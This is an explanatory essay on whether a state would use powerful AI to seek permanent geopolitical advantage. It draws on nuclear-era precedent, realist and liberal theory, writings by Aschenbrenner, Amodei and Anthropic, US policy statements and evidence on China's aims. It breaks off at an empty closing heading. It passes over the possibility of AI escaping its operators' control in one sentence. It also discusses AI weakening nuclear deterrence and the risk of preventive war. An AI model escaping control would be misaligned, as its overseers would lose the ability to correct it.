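# Would a state seek permanent advantage through AI? The evidence of past technological leads and nuclear non-proliferation

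## What the question asks

States have become rivals over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. Some analysts think the first state to build powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work, could put every other state permanently behind it. They also expect governments to try to win that position, or to keep a rival from winning it. An obvious objection is that the United States alone had nuclear weapons from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet Union's, on 29 August 1949, and did not use them to rule the world. Why, then, expect a state to seek permanent advantage through AI?

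The puzzle has at least two answers. In a discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong essay, one participant thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Another wrote that it "did not and could not" have used its bombs to assert superiority over the Soviet Union. If the United States could have dominated the world and declined, its choice is evidence about what states want. If it could not, its restraint is hardly evidence at all, and a later state with better means, perhaps through AI, might behave quite differently.

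It helps to separate what a state could do (its capability), what it would choose to do (its intention), and what other governments believe about both (their perception). Much of the disagreement about AI and world power comes from people using evidence about one of these to answer a question about another.

### From a lead to permanent advantage

A state has a technological lead when it has a capability, or a better version of one, that its rivals do not yet have. Leads are common, and most do not give the leading state control over other states. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to secure the governments it wanted there. Mateusz, who examined the case for an AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites these wars to show that being much stronger than an opponent is not enough to subjugate it.

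A decisive strategic advantage is far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Mateusz quotes his definition, which is technological and other superiority great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A state meets this definition if it could dominate the world, whether or not it ever tries. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. For example, a government with a thousand nuclear warheads can destroy any country without being able to govern it.

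A state could, in principle, have a decisive strategic advantage and not keep it. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, another LessWrong essay, describes a scenario in which a nuclear-armed state is the first to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field) and could then dominate everyone else. Its government instead uses the system to distribute power more evenly, gives up its own power, and lets all people have a roughly equal say in the future. According to the essay, this would probably not happen often, and it is implausible that several groups in turn would hold such an advantage without using it to make their own influence permanent. But the scenario is coherent, which shows that having a decisive advantage does not by definition mean keeping it.

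A permanent advantage is a lead in power that rivals cannot undo by catching up, forming alliances or retaliating, for as long as the leader wants to keep it. The leader need not last forever or always want the lead. Some writers build duration into the older term, "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses it to mean the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Bostrom's narrower sense is more useful here, because whether an advantage would last is one of the questions in dispute.

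Entrenchment is deliberate action by a leader to stop its lead from eroding. Bostrom (2005) described it in *What is a Singleton?*, arguing that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up. He defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and added that it might be perpetually stable once formed. These claims are about what could happen, not about what a particular government would want.

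A permanent advantage might also arise without entrenchment. Suppose AI systems take over AI research, so that better AI speeds up further improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the expectation, common among people who think AI will bring dominance, that any gap between the leader and the rest could then only grow, even if the leader did nothing to hold its rivals back. A state might also try to entrench its lead and fail, for example if it forbids the export of its best machines and its rivals build their own.

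### Three motives that look alike

"What a state wants" is shorthand for what the people who decide on its behalf are trying to achieve, and those people change over time. The claim that a state has a motive to pursue permanent advantage through AI could mean three things.

A government might want a permanent advantage for security, for the freedom to set terms for everyone else, or because it believes its values ought to prevail. Mateusz separates the claim that American dominance would be good from three others: that AI could give dominance, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best bet once rivals react. A person can accept that AI could give dominance and reject the other claims.

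A government might instead be motivated by denial, wanting to keep a rival from holding such power without wishing to rule anyone itself. According to Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad*, the most common American argument for speed is that the country must reach the threshold of hegemonic power before China does. This argument mixes denial with ambition, and it is hard to see how it could avoid doing so. If such power is attainable, the surest way to keep it from a rival is to take it first, so a state that set out only to deny it could become the sole holder of a permanent advantage it had never particularly wanted. Other methods of denial, such as sabotage, treaties and bans on exporting AI chips, need not make the state that uses them dominant.

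Fear that a rival wants permanent advantage is a belief about the rival's intentions rather than a goal. It can lead a government to race, negotiate or attack. A government can also pursue denial without this fear, working to keep a rival from acquiring overwhelming power even if it thinks the rival's present leaders are harmless. Patell and Guest explain why with what they call the type shift problem. Officials are replaced and the aims of those who stay can change, so a sincere promise today does not guarantee what a future government will do. A rival may also suspect that American preferences will turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

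Foreign observers find it hard to tell whether a government is building data centres to rule others or to avoid being ruled, since it would order the same chips either way. Private companies do most of the building, which adds to the confusion because observers may not believe that the companies are separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts studying AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.

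### Why a false belief is enough

To act on a motive, someone has to believe that the prize is attainable. Whether that belief is true affects whether the attempt succeeds, but not whether anyone makes it.

The standard illustration is the origin of the atomic bomb. Belfield and Ruhl (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recall that most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, did so chiefly because they thought Nazi Germany was developing one and could not be allowed a monopoly. Germany had no bomb, and the scientists' mistaken belief was part of the reason the United States built one.

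The same can hold for AI. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage will ever be possible, but they argue that foreign governments might still take extreme action to prevent one. They list three doubts that a rival of the United States might have: whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would want to use it to destroy the rival's independence.

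Suppose, using invented numbers, that planners in Beijing see a 50% chance that the advantage is possible. If it is possible, they see a 40% chance that the United States will get it, and if the United States gets it, a 30% chance that it will use it against them in this way. The chance of the outcome they dread is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. A government that sees its own survival at stake may find that high enough to act on, even if it thinks the outcome unlikely. If the planners became more confident of American intentions and lowered the last figure from 30% to 10%, the total would fall to 2% without any change in the technology.

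How long the planners expect the danger to last also matters. Patell and Guest note that rivals might believe an American advantage would be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or gain some other strength. A government that expects to catch up in five years has a reason to wait that a government facing permanent inferiority lacks.

### Chips, submarines and preventive war

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from advanced chips, which are scarce because very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading chips. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a rival who steals a leading model still needs chips to run it at scale. A government that wants to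 slow another country's AI therefore tends to start with the hardware.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States get it by making some of their weapons hard to find, on submarines or mobile land-based launchers. It is the largest obstacle to turning a technological lead into world domination. If a country can lose most of its forces in a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, the attacker cannot simply dictate terms, however advanced its AI is. An advantage over a nuclear power would be decisive only if the leading state could reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could bear.

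AI might help with that. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* describes how better sensors and data processing could expose submarines and mobile missiles, but also how the same technology could hide them again with better decoys. An OpenAI paper on international security illustrates the possible speed with a thought experiment. In it, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first goes to sea, the science of finding submarines is then fifty years beyond where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retires.

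Retaliation also has to be believable. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail if two sides have different beliefs about how much harm one of them can inflict, or how likely it is to do so. A submarine fleet that would survive an attack may still not deter an enemy that wrongly believes it can find the submarines.

A state wages preventive war when it attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to head off an imminent attack. A government that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now, even with no present quarrel. A state with a technological lead might strike to keep it, and a state that is falling behind might strike before the lead becomes decisive.

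### The positions and where they part

The position closest to the popular idea of an AI race is that a state would seek permanent advantage if it saw one within reach, because the prize is immense and coming second could mean losing for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, states the military premise of this position in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he writes that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage".

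Sceptics answer that states with large leads have usually lacked the means or the will to make them permanent, and that a leader in AI would probably be no different.

The remaining position is that fear of domination by a rival is enough to cause races, sabotage or war, even if a state does not want to dominate anyone itself.

A person could hold the last of these views together with either of the others. The views differ most on whether dominance is attainable. Those who expect it think automated research would turn a small lead into a huge one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that progress may be continuous enough that no single step in capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the same thing as powerful AI.) The argument from fear requires only that governments take the possibility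 of dominance seriously.

They also disagree about what explains past restraint. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarizes his book, Bostrom treats the atomic monopoly as a real opportunity for dominance that the United States passed up because of risk, cost and the difficulty of coordinating internally. If that is right, a safer and cheaper route to dominance might tempt a government that the bomb did not. Someone who thinks the opportunity never existed has less restraint to explain, but can no longer cite the best example of a state choosing not to dominate others.

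The two motives lead to different advice. If a state wants to dominate, promises are of little use, and its rivals will look for ways to resist or to gain the advantage first. Reassurance could help states that are mainly afraid of each other, but only if each can judge what the other has and what it intends to do, which is difficult. The Modern War Institute article points out that aircraft could collect radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and that there is unlikely to be comparable evidence when a rival's AI crosses a critical threshold.

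## The case that a state would seek permanent advantage

The argument that a state would seek permanent advantage through AI has four premises:

1. Powerful AI can give one state decisive superiority over the others.
2. That state can keep its superiority.
3. A state that could have such superiority would want it, or would at least rather have it than let a rival have it.
4. Governments come to believe all this early enough to act on it.

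The case also rests on the often unstated premise that the leading state can control its own AI, since without that control it would have no advantage to keep. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect AI to escape human control mostly agree about how fast the technology will advance, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it.

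### Why a peaceful state might still want it

The best-known theory behind the third premise is offensive realism, which the political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that every great power has some ability to attack the others, and that no government can be certain what another intends. He also assumes that states want above all to survive, and that they think rationally about how to do so.

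Mearsheimer concludes that great powers will look for chances to gain power at each other's expense. A government that has nobody to call for help, and cannot rule out an attack by a neighbour, is safest when it is much stronger than that neighbour. It cannot know how much strength it will need in twenty years, so it has no obvious point at which to stop short of dominance. The argument does not depend on leaders being greedy, cruel or reckless. Mearsheimer expects states to weigh each gain against the sacrifices and risks, and to pass up those that aren't worth it.

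Mearsheimer thought it was practically impossible for a state to dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross an ocean to conquer another great power. The most a state can normally hope for is to dominate its own region, as the United States does in the Americas, and to stop any other state from doing the same elsewhere. The one exception was a state with clear nuclear superiority, meaning that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Such a state could achieve global hegemony. It might gain this superiority by being the only nuclear power, or by finding a way to neutralise everyone else's weapons. Mearsheimer considered this unlikely, because its rivals would go to great lengths to keep their ability to strike back.

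Mearsheimer was writing about nuclear forces, but his exception is very close to what some people now expect AI to provide. If AI could find submarines and stop missiles, it would open the one route to global hegemony that he recognised, and by his reasoning any great power that noticed the route would be strongly tempted to take it. He does not expect democracies to behave better than dictatorships, whereas the AI writers below mostly argue that a long American lead would be safe because the United States is a democracy.

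### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases the military case on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army, but he estimates that its technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself very quickly.

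He expects the advantage to hold against nuclear powers too. He imagines better sensors for finding submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The factories matter because he also expects explosive economic growth, at rates that could reach tens of percent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade.

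The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than these figures suggest. It is good evidence that a better-equipped force can destroy an army with few losses of its own. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, so we can learn little from the war about whether such a force could disarm a nuclear state or control a defeated one.

Aschenbrenner puts no end date on the advantage. He warns that a country a few months behind could be "permanently left behind", and that a dictator with superintelligence could eliminate nearly every historical threat to his rule. He wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years and to use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to check that they can trust their systems. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise of noninterference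 in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of dangerous AI. This deal is far milder than conquest, but its effect could still be permanent, because China would be agreeing not to build what it needed to catch up.

Aschenbrenner's evidence about motives is thinner than his evidence about weapons. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and relies instead on its record of repression and on a general claim that anyone with this much power would find it hard to resist using it. That claim must also apply to an American president. Aschenbrenner answers that he hopes the American tradition of letting different values flourish will prevail.

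### Amodei's entente and Anthropic's 2028

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends a similar policy but is less sure how long a lead would last. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries to gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would then use its military superiority as a threat and offer access to the benefits of AI to countries that joined. More and more countries would join, until even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to stop competing with it.

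Amodei wrote that democracies might turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", and that the optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and many people in the West believed that liberal democracy had won for good. He therefore hopes for a permanent advantage, although the one he asks for might be brief. He called the plan his current best guess and expected it to be very difficult.

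In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that if China could not get the millions of chips it needed, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while. He thought it unclear whether this would last, but said a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help to build better AI. He did not think parity would be safe either, since China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses and pull ahead. This is close to Mearsheimer's reasoning that a balance of power does not reassure a state that fears the balance will tip. Amodei added that the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that they should still share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

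By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about what a leader in AI could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he compares a country without powerful AI, facing a military that has it, to mice at war with humans. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would be reliable, and he fears a "runaway advantage" in which each generation of AI builds the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. He therefore wants democracies to achieve "predominance" and use it to defend themselves, contain autocracies, and limit the abuse of AI within those autocracies. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes well beyond self-defence. But he thinks democratic governments could abuse AI too, and would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

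In a footnote, Amodei writes that withholding chips could delay the autocracies by no more than "a few years", because they will eventually make their own. A delay that short leads to a runaway and possibly permanent advantage for the democracies only if AI starts to improve itself rapidly before the delay ends. If that happens later, China will have its own chips and the lead may be gone. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on his forecast that rapid self-improvement will very likely begin soon enough.

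Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the most exact figures. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and proposed extending this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the paper's favourable scenario, Chinese laboratories do not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The United States and its allies use that time to set the rules for AI, secure their computer networks and deter aggression. They also gain leverage over Beijing in negotiations on AI, trade and strategic competition.

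Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe "an ongoing contest for advantage". On its face this is not a claim about permanent advantage, since China keeps reaching the same capabilities a year or two later. The favourable scenario is harder to read that way, because the American lead is still growing in 2028. Better AI attracts more allies and technical talent, which extend the lead further. Anthropic also argues that an advantage in compute produces better algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself". A lead that kept growing in this way would not be temporary, even if it began at 12 months.

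Such forecasts call for some caution. Amadori and colleagues quote an earlier pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds. In May 2026 Anthropic still described Chinese laboratories as close behind. It blamed smuggled chips, the use of data centres abroad, and the training of Chinese models on the output of American ones. The prediction could still come true, because some of the later rounds have not happened yet, but it would fail if rivals caught up by any means, including smuggling and copying.

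### What American officials mean by dominance

These writers advise governments, so their advice is only indirect evidence of what governments want. Some of them also have money at stake. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how technology companies have used the threat of China to win defence contracts and argue against regulation. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to look at what officials have said and done.

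The strongest evidence for the fourth premise comes from the Biden administration. According to Transformer, several of its senior members came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. They responded by restricting China's access to chips to slow it down. So at least some officials of one government accepted much of the argument and acted on it, although they may have been trying to keep China from gaining that dominance rather than to gain it for the United States.

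The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Mateusz reports. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The commission has no power to make policy, and a state could want AGI first without wanting to rule with it.

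The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) uses bolder language. Its first sentence, as quoted by Asia Times (2025), describes a national race for "global dominance" in AI. Donald Trump says in a statement at the front of the plan that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Someone who had just read Aschenbrenner could take this as an announcement that the United States meant to put its rivals permanently behind it.

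The surrounding text mostly describes a more ordinary goal. According to the plan's next sentence, the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and reaps "broad economic and military benefits". The *AI Action Plan* website refers to "economic and security" benefits. A day after the launch, the White House described the aim in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) as cementing the country's position as "the global AI powerhouse". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a White House release (2025) that America "must continue to be the dominant force" in AI and that the world should keep running on American technology. If the United States was already dominant in 2025, when Chinese companies were releasing competitive models, then a country can be dominant in Rubio's sense while rivals are still able to challenge it.

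David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, gave the clearest definition of winning. Transformer quotes him as saying it means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack is everything from the chips to the software that runs on them. This is a goal about market share. Sacks also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage over China within a few years would probably not want to sell China the chips needed to build it. His colleague Sriram Krishnan rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, calling it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AI has advanced quickly since then, and officials who thought powerful AI was far away could change their minds or be replaced by people who disagree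 with them.

The military meaning is also present, since the plan counts military benefits among the rewards and calls for the Department of Defense to adopt AI faster. The meaning of permanent rule is much harder to find. Trump's phrase "achieve and maintain" comes closest, because it has no end date. But a country can try to stay ahead indefinitely by winning each new round of competition, as a company does with its products, without seeking a position from which its rivals can never recover. The plan's language fits the aim of staying ahead better.

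Officials were still speaking in similar terms in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This rules out a shared standard, but the claim is limited to standards. Around the same time, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

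Some people outside government have openly called for permanent advantage. In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025), J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, wrote that "we can afford no peer competitor in AI" and that America "must always dominate". He reasons that a country that falls behind may never catch up, and that if China dominated AI, Americans would not recover their sovereignty in their lifetimes. He argues for permanent dominance out of fear of China, and does not claim that Americans ought to rule anyone.

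### Which premises the advocates argue for

Mateusz separates four theses, which the table below uses as columns to check how much of the case each advocate makes. He finds that people usually debate whether racing is the best bet even after rivals react, and leave the other three theses in the background. That is not quite true of the advocates here, who say a good deal about the other three.

| | AI could give a decisive advantage | The US can get it soon | Its dominance would be good | Racing is best even after rivals react |
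|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Argues for it at length | Yes, if laboratories stop theft of their secrets | Yes, given the Communist Party's record | Argues that treaties would collapse; assumes China will race |
| Amodei | Thinks it a serious risk | Yes, if chip bans hold for a few years | Yes for democracies, within limits | Argues that autocracies would not stop if democracies did |
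| Anthropic | Claims only a large advantage | Argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months | Argues that democracies should set the rules | Argues that a close race would be worse for safety |

Mateusz equates Amodei's "robust military superiority" with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. That reading seems too strong for the 2024 essay, where the coalition still has to bargain with its adversaries, and even more so for Anthropic's 2026 paper.

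His objection to the last column is more serious. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might start a similar project or even attack. Aschenbrenner accepts that a tight race would give both sides strong reasons to strike first. His remedy is a longer American lead, which is also what a frightened rival would most want to prevent. Mateusz adds that if a decisive advantage turns out to be unattainable, the race could leave both countries in something like the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, with neither able to dominate and both in more danger than before.

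Mateusz also complains that advocates of racing rarely explain what the United States would do with its lead. The main exception he names is Amodei's carrot-and-stick strategy, and Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is another partial answer. But neither explains in detail what would happen if China refused. The coalition could then attack or sabotage Chinese AI projects, or it could wait while China caught up. Mateusz doubts that an American government would attack, and if it didn't, its lead might last only until China could build its own chips.

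None of the four theses is a prediction that a state would seek permanent advantage. The claim that American dominance would be good is a value judgement, and a president could agree with it but still decide that seeking it was too dangerous. Predicting that a state would seek permanent advantage requires either Mearsheimer's theory or evidence about particular governments. That evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Chinese planners usually compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. Mateusz found that the Chinese leadership wants to lead in AI and gain economic and military strength from it, but found no clear statement that it seeks world domination. In Mearsheimer's theory, however, a government's present intentions are a poor guide to what it will do once dominance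 is within reach.

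## The case that states do not behave this way

Many important technologies appeared first in one state. Britain industrialised before anyone else, European empires had better guns and ships than the peoples they colonised, and the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years. None of these leaders stayed ahead of all its rivals permanently. Sceptics infer from this record that, since leaders so regularly fail to make their leads permanent, they are probably not driven by a plan to do so, and that a leader in AI is unlikely to be either.

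An essay published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the record to AI. Its author expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the author doubts that the United States would have a monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". This supports the conclusion that a state could not keep an AI lead, but a government might still want to keep one and try to do so.

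### What the induction needs

Past leads are evidence about motives only when the leader could have made its lead permanent and chose not to. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates chances from a track record, shows how much such cases matter. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that we knew nothing beforehand.

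Suppose a historian lists ten great technological leads and finds that no leader sought permanent advantage. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, that the next leader will seek it. But if only two of the ten had the means to make their advantage permanent, only those two made a real choice, and the probability rises to 1/4. If none of them had the means, the probability is 1/2, the same as before any cases were counted.

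A list of outcomes also does not distinguish a government that tried to hold its rivals back permanently but was overtaken from one that never tried.

Another gap in the induction is that AI may not belong on the list. Earlier leads faded as rivals copied or bought the technology, and having it first usually did little to help a state invent the next version sooner. AI may be different because automated research could widen a small lead, as *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS paper on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, also argues. The rate at which older leads faded would then be a poor guide. A sceptic can answer that the list already includes the atomic bomb, which also seemed unprecedented at the time.

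The sceptical case could hold even if an AI lead would last, because leaders may hold back for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

### Why a leader might hold back

Ruling other countries is expensive. A government needs soldiers, police and officials for as long as it rules unwilling people, and it can often get more from their skilled workers and companies by trading with them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) criticize Aschenbrenner on grounds of cost. They think he assumes that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost.

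This argument works better against empire than against permanent advantage. A leading state could stay ahead permanently without governing anyone if it could stop its rivals from building powerful AI. That might take inspectors and occasional sabotage rather than an occupying army. AI could also make occupation cheaper if machines did the work of police and informers.

The leading state's own citizens also have reasons to object. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Legislators, judges and soldiers who foresaw this might refuse to help. Until now, governments have needed such people to do anything on a large scale, but their refusal would matter less if AI could replace them.

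A bid to dominate everyone would also threaten the allies that make America's lead possible, since the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its best AI chips. Even much smaller demands have caused friction. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that American export rules had dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China against their will, and that both were still resisting parts of the rules. They would presumably resist much more if they expected to end up under American control. If the United States could make everything at home, its government would have less reason to worry about allies' objections.

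### Ikenberry's strategic restraint

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave the best-known account of why a dominant state might limit itself. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied what the winners of major wars did with their power, chiefly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. In his account, the winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will accept as legitimate. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment. The winner can reassure them through what Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint", tying itself to rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power and give weaker states a say.

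The winner gains from this because it expects its power to decline. It gives up some of what it could take now, and in return the others accept an arrangement that will still favour it when it is weaker. It also avoids having to enforce every demand. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making this bargain, because foreigners can watch their politics, lobby their officials and see that their policies are hard to change quickly. His main example of success is the institutions that the United States helped to found in the 1940s, including NATO and the International Monetary Fund.

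A realist can accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite lesson. On Ikenberry's own account, the winner restrains itself to lock in a favourable order, so restraint is a way to make an advantage last, and it takes fewer resources than conquest. Mearsheimer objects on different grounds. He has long argued that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among states, and so do little to restrain a great power that wants to break their rules. These two replies are hard to reconcile, since an institution too weak to bind the winner is probably also too weak to protect the winner's interests after it declines.

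The first reply is harder to answer, but the kind of advantage Ikenberry describes falls well short of permanent advantage, because weaker states remain free to grow. West Germany and Japan became two of the world's largest economies inside the American order. A leading state that accepts such growth wants its influence to last but does not try to keep other states weak.

AI creates a problem for Ikenberry's theory that earlier technologies did not. In that theory, the winner makes concessions because it expects to be weaker later. A government that believed AI would keep it ahead indefinitely would not expect this, so it would have less reason to make them.

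### The evidence on China's aims

If every great power is tempted to seek permanent advantage, China should show some sign of it, since it is the closest competitor to the United States. Most specialists who have looked see little evidence that it does.

China's AI+ initiative is mainly about spreading AI through the country's industry, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only in a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to no particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

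Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". He thinks AI+ closely matches how the party saw AI six years earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to "turbocharge" a wide range of industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), describes China as racing simultaneously to make models more efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build them into physical machines such as robots and cars.

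The Chinese government's inaction is better evidence than its written statements. Transformer reports no concerted state move to centralise compute, which a serious national project to build AGI by the American method would need. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a government set on winning that race would have a strong reason to pool them, but they remain spread among competing companies. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke also found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They added that a law China passed that year, which promised stronger protection for private business, hinted at less state control.

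Ó hÉigeartaigh's book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes the broadest version of the argument. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that almost only people in the West promote the stronger forms of the race story. He thinks the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not all independent. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his chapter when they conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". Sheehan and Chan study Chinese policy themselves, so their agreement with him is stronger evidence.

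### What quiet documents leave open

Governments base their official plans on the technology they expect to have. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. If that is why Chinese plans are modest, the plans could change as soon as the advisers changed their minds.

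China's aims may also be modest because its resources are limited. Chan told the committee that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He thinks Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack chips and capital. It is therefore hard to tell whether China does not want to race or cannot yet afford to. The same difficulty weakens the argument from precedent.

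China is working to remove one of these limits by making its own chips. Chan describes the effort as "Manhattan Project-like" and says that American export bans accelerated it. The immediate purpose is to stop foreigners from cutting off China's chip supply, but the same chips could later serve a more ambitious policy.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) dispute the claim that China is uninterested in AGI. They write that it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is following several routes to it, including AI inspired by the brain and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. On this view, work on factory robots, which Chan treats as a separate race, could be part of the race to AGI. The two readings are closer than they sound, because the state can pay for research on AGI without making it a national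 priority. Even making it a priority would not show that China wanted a permanent lead over its rivals.

### Chinese statements since the middle of 2026

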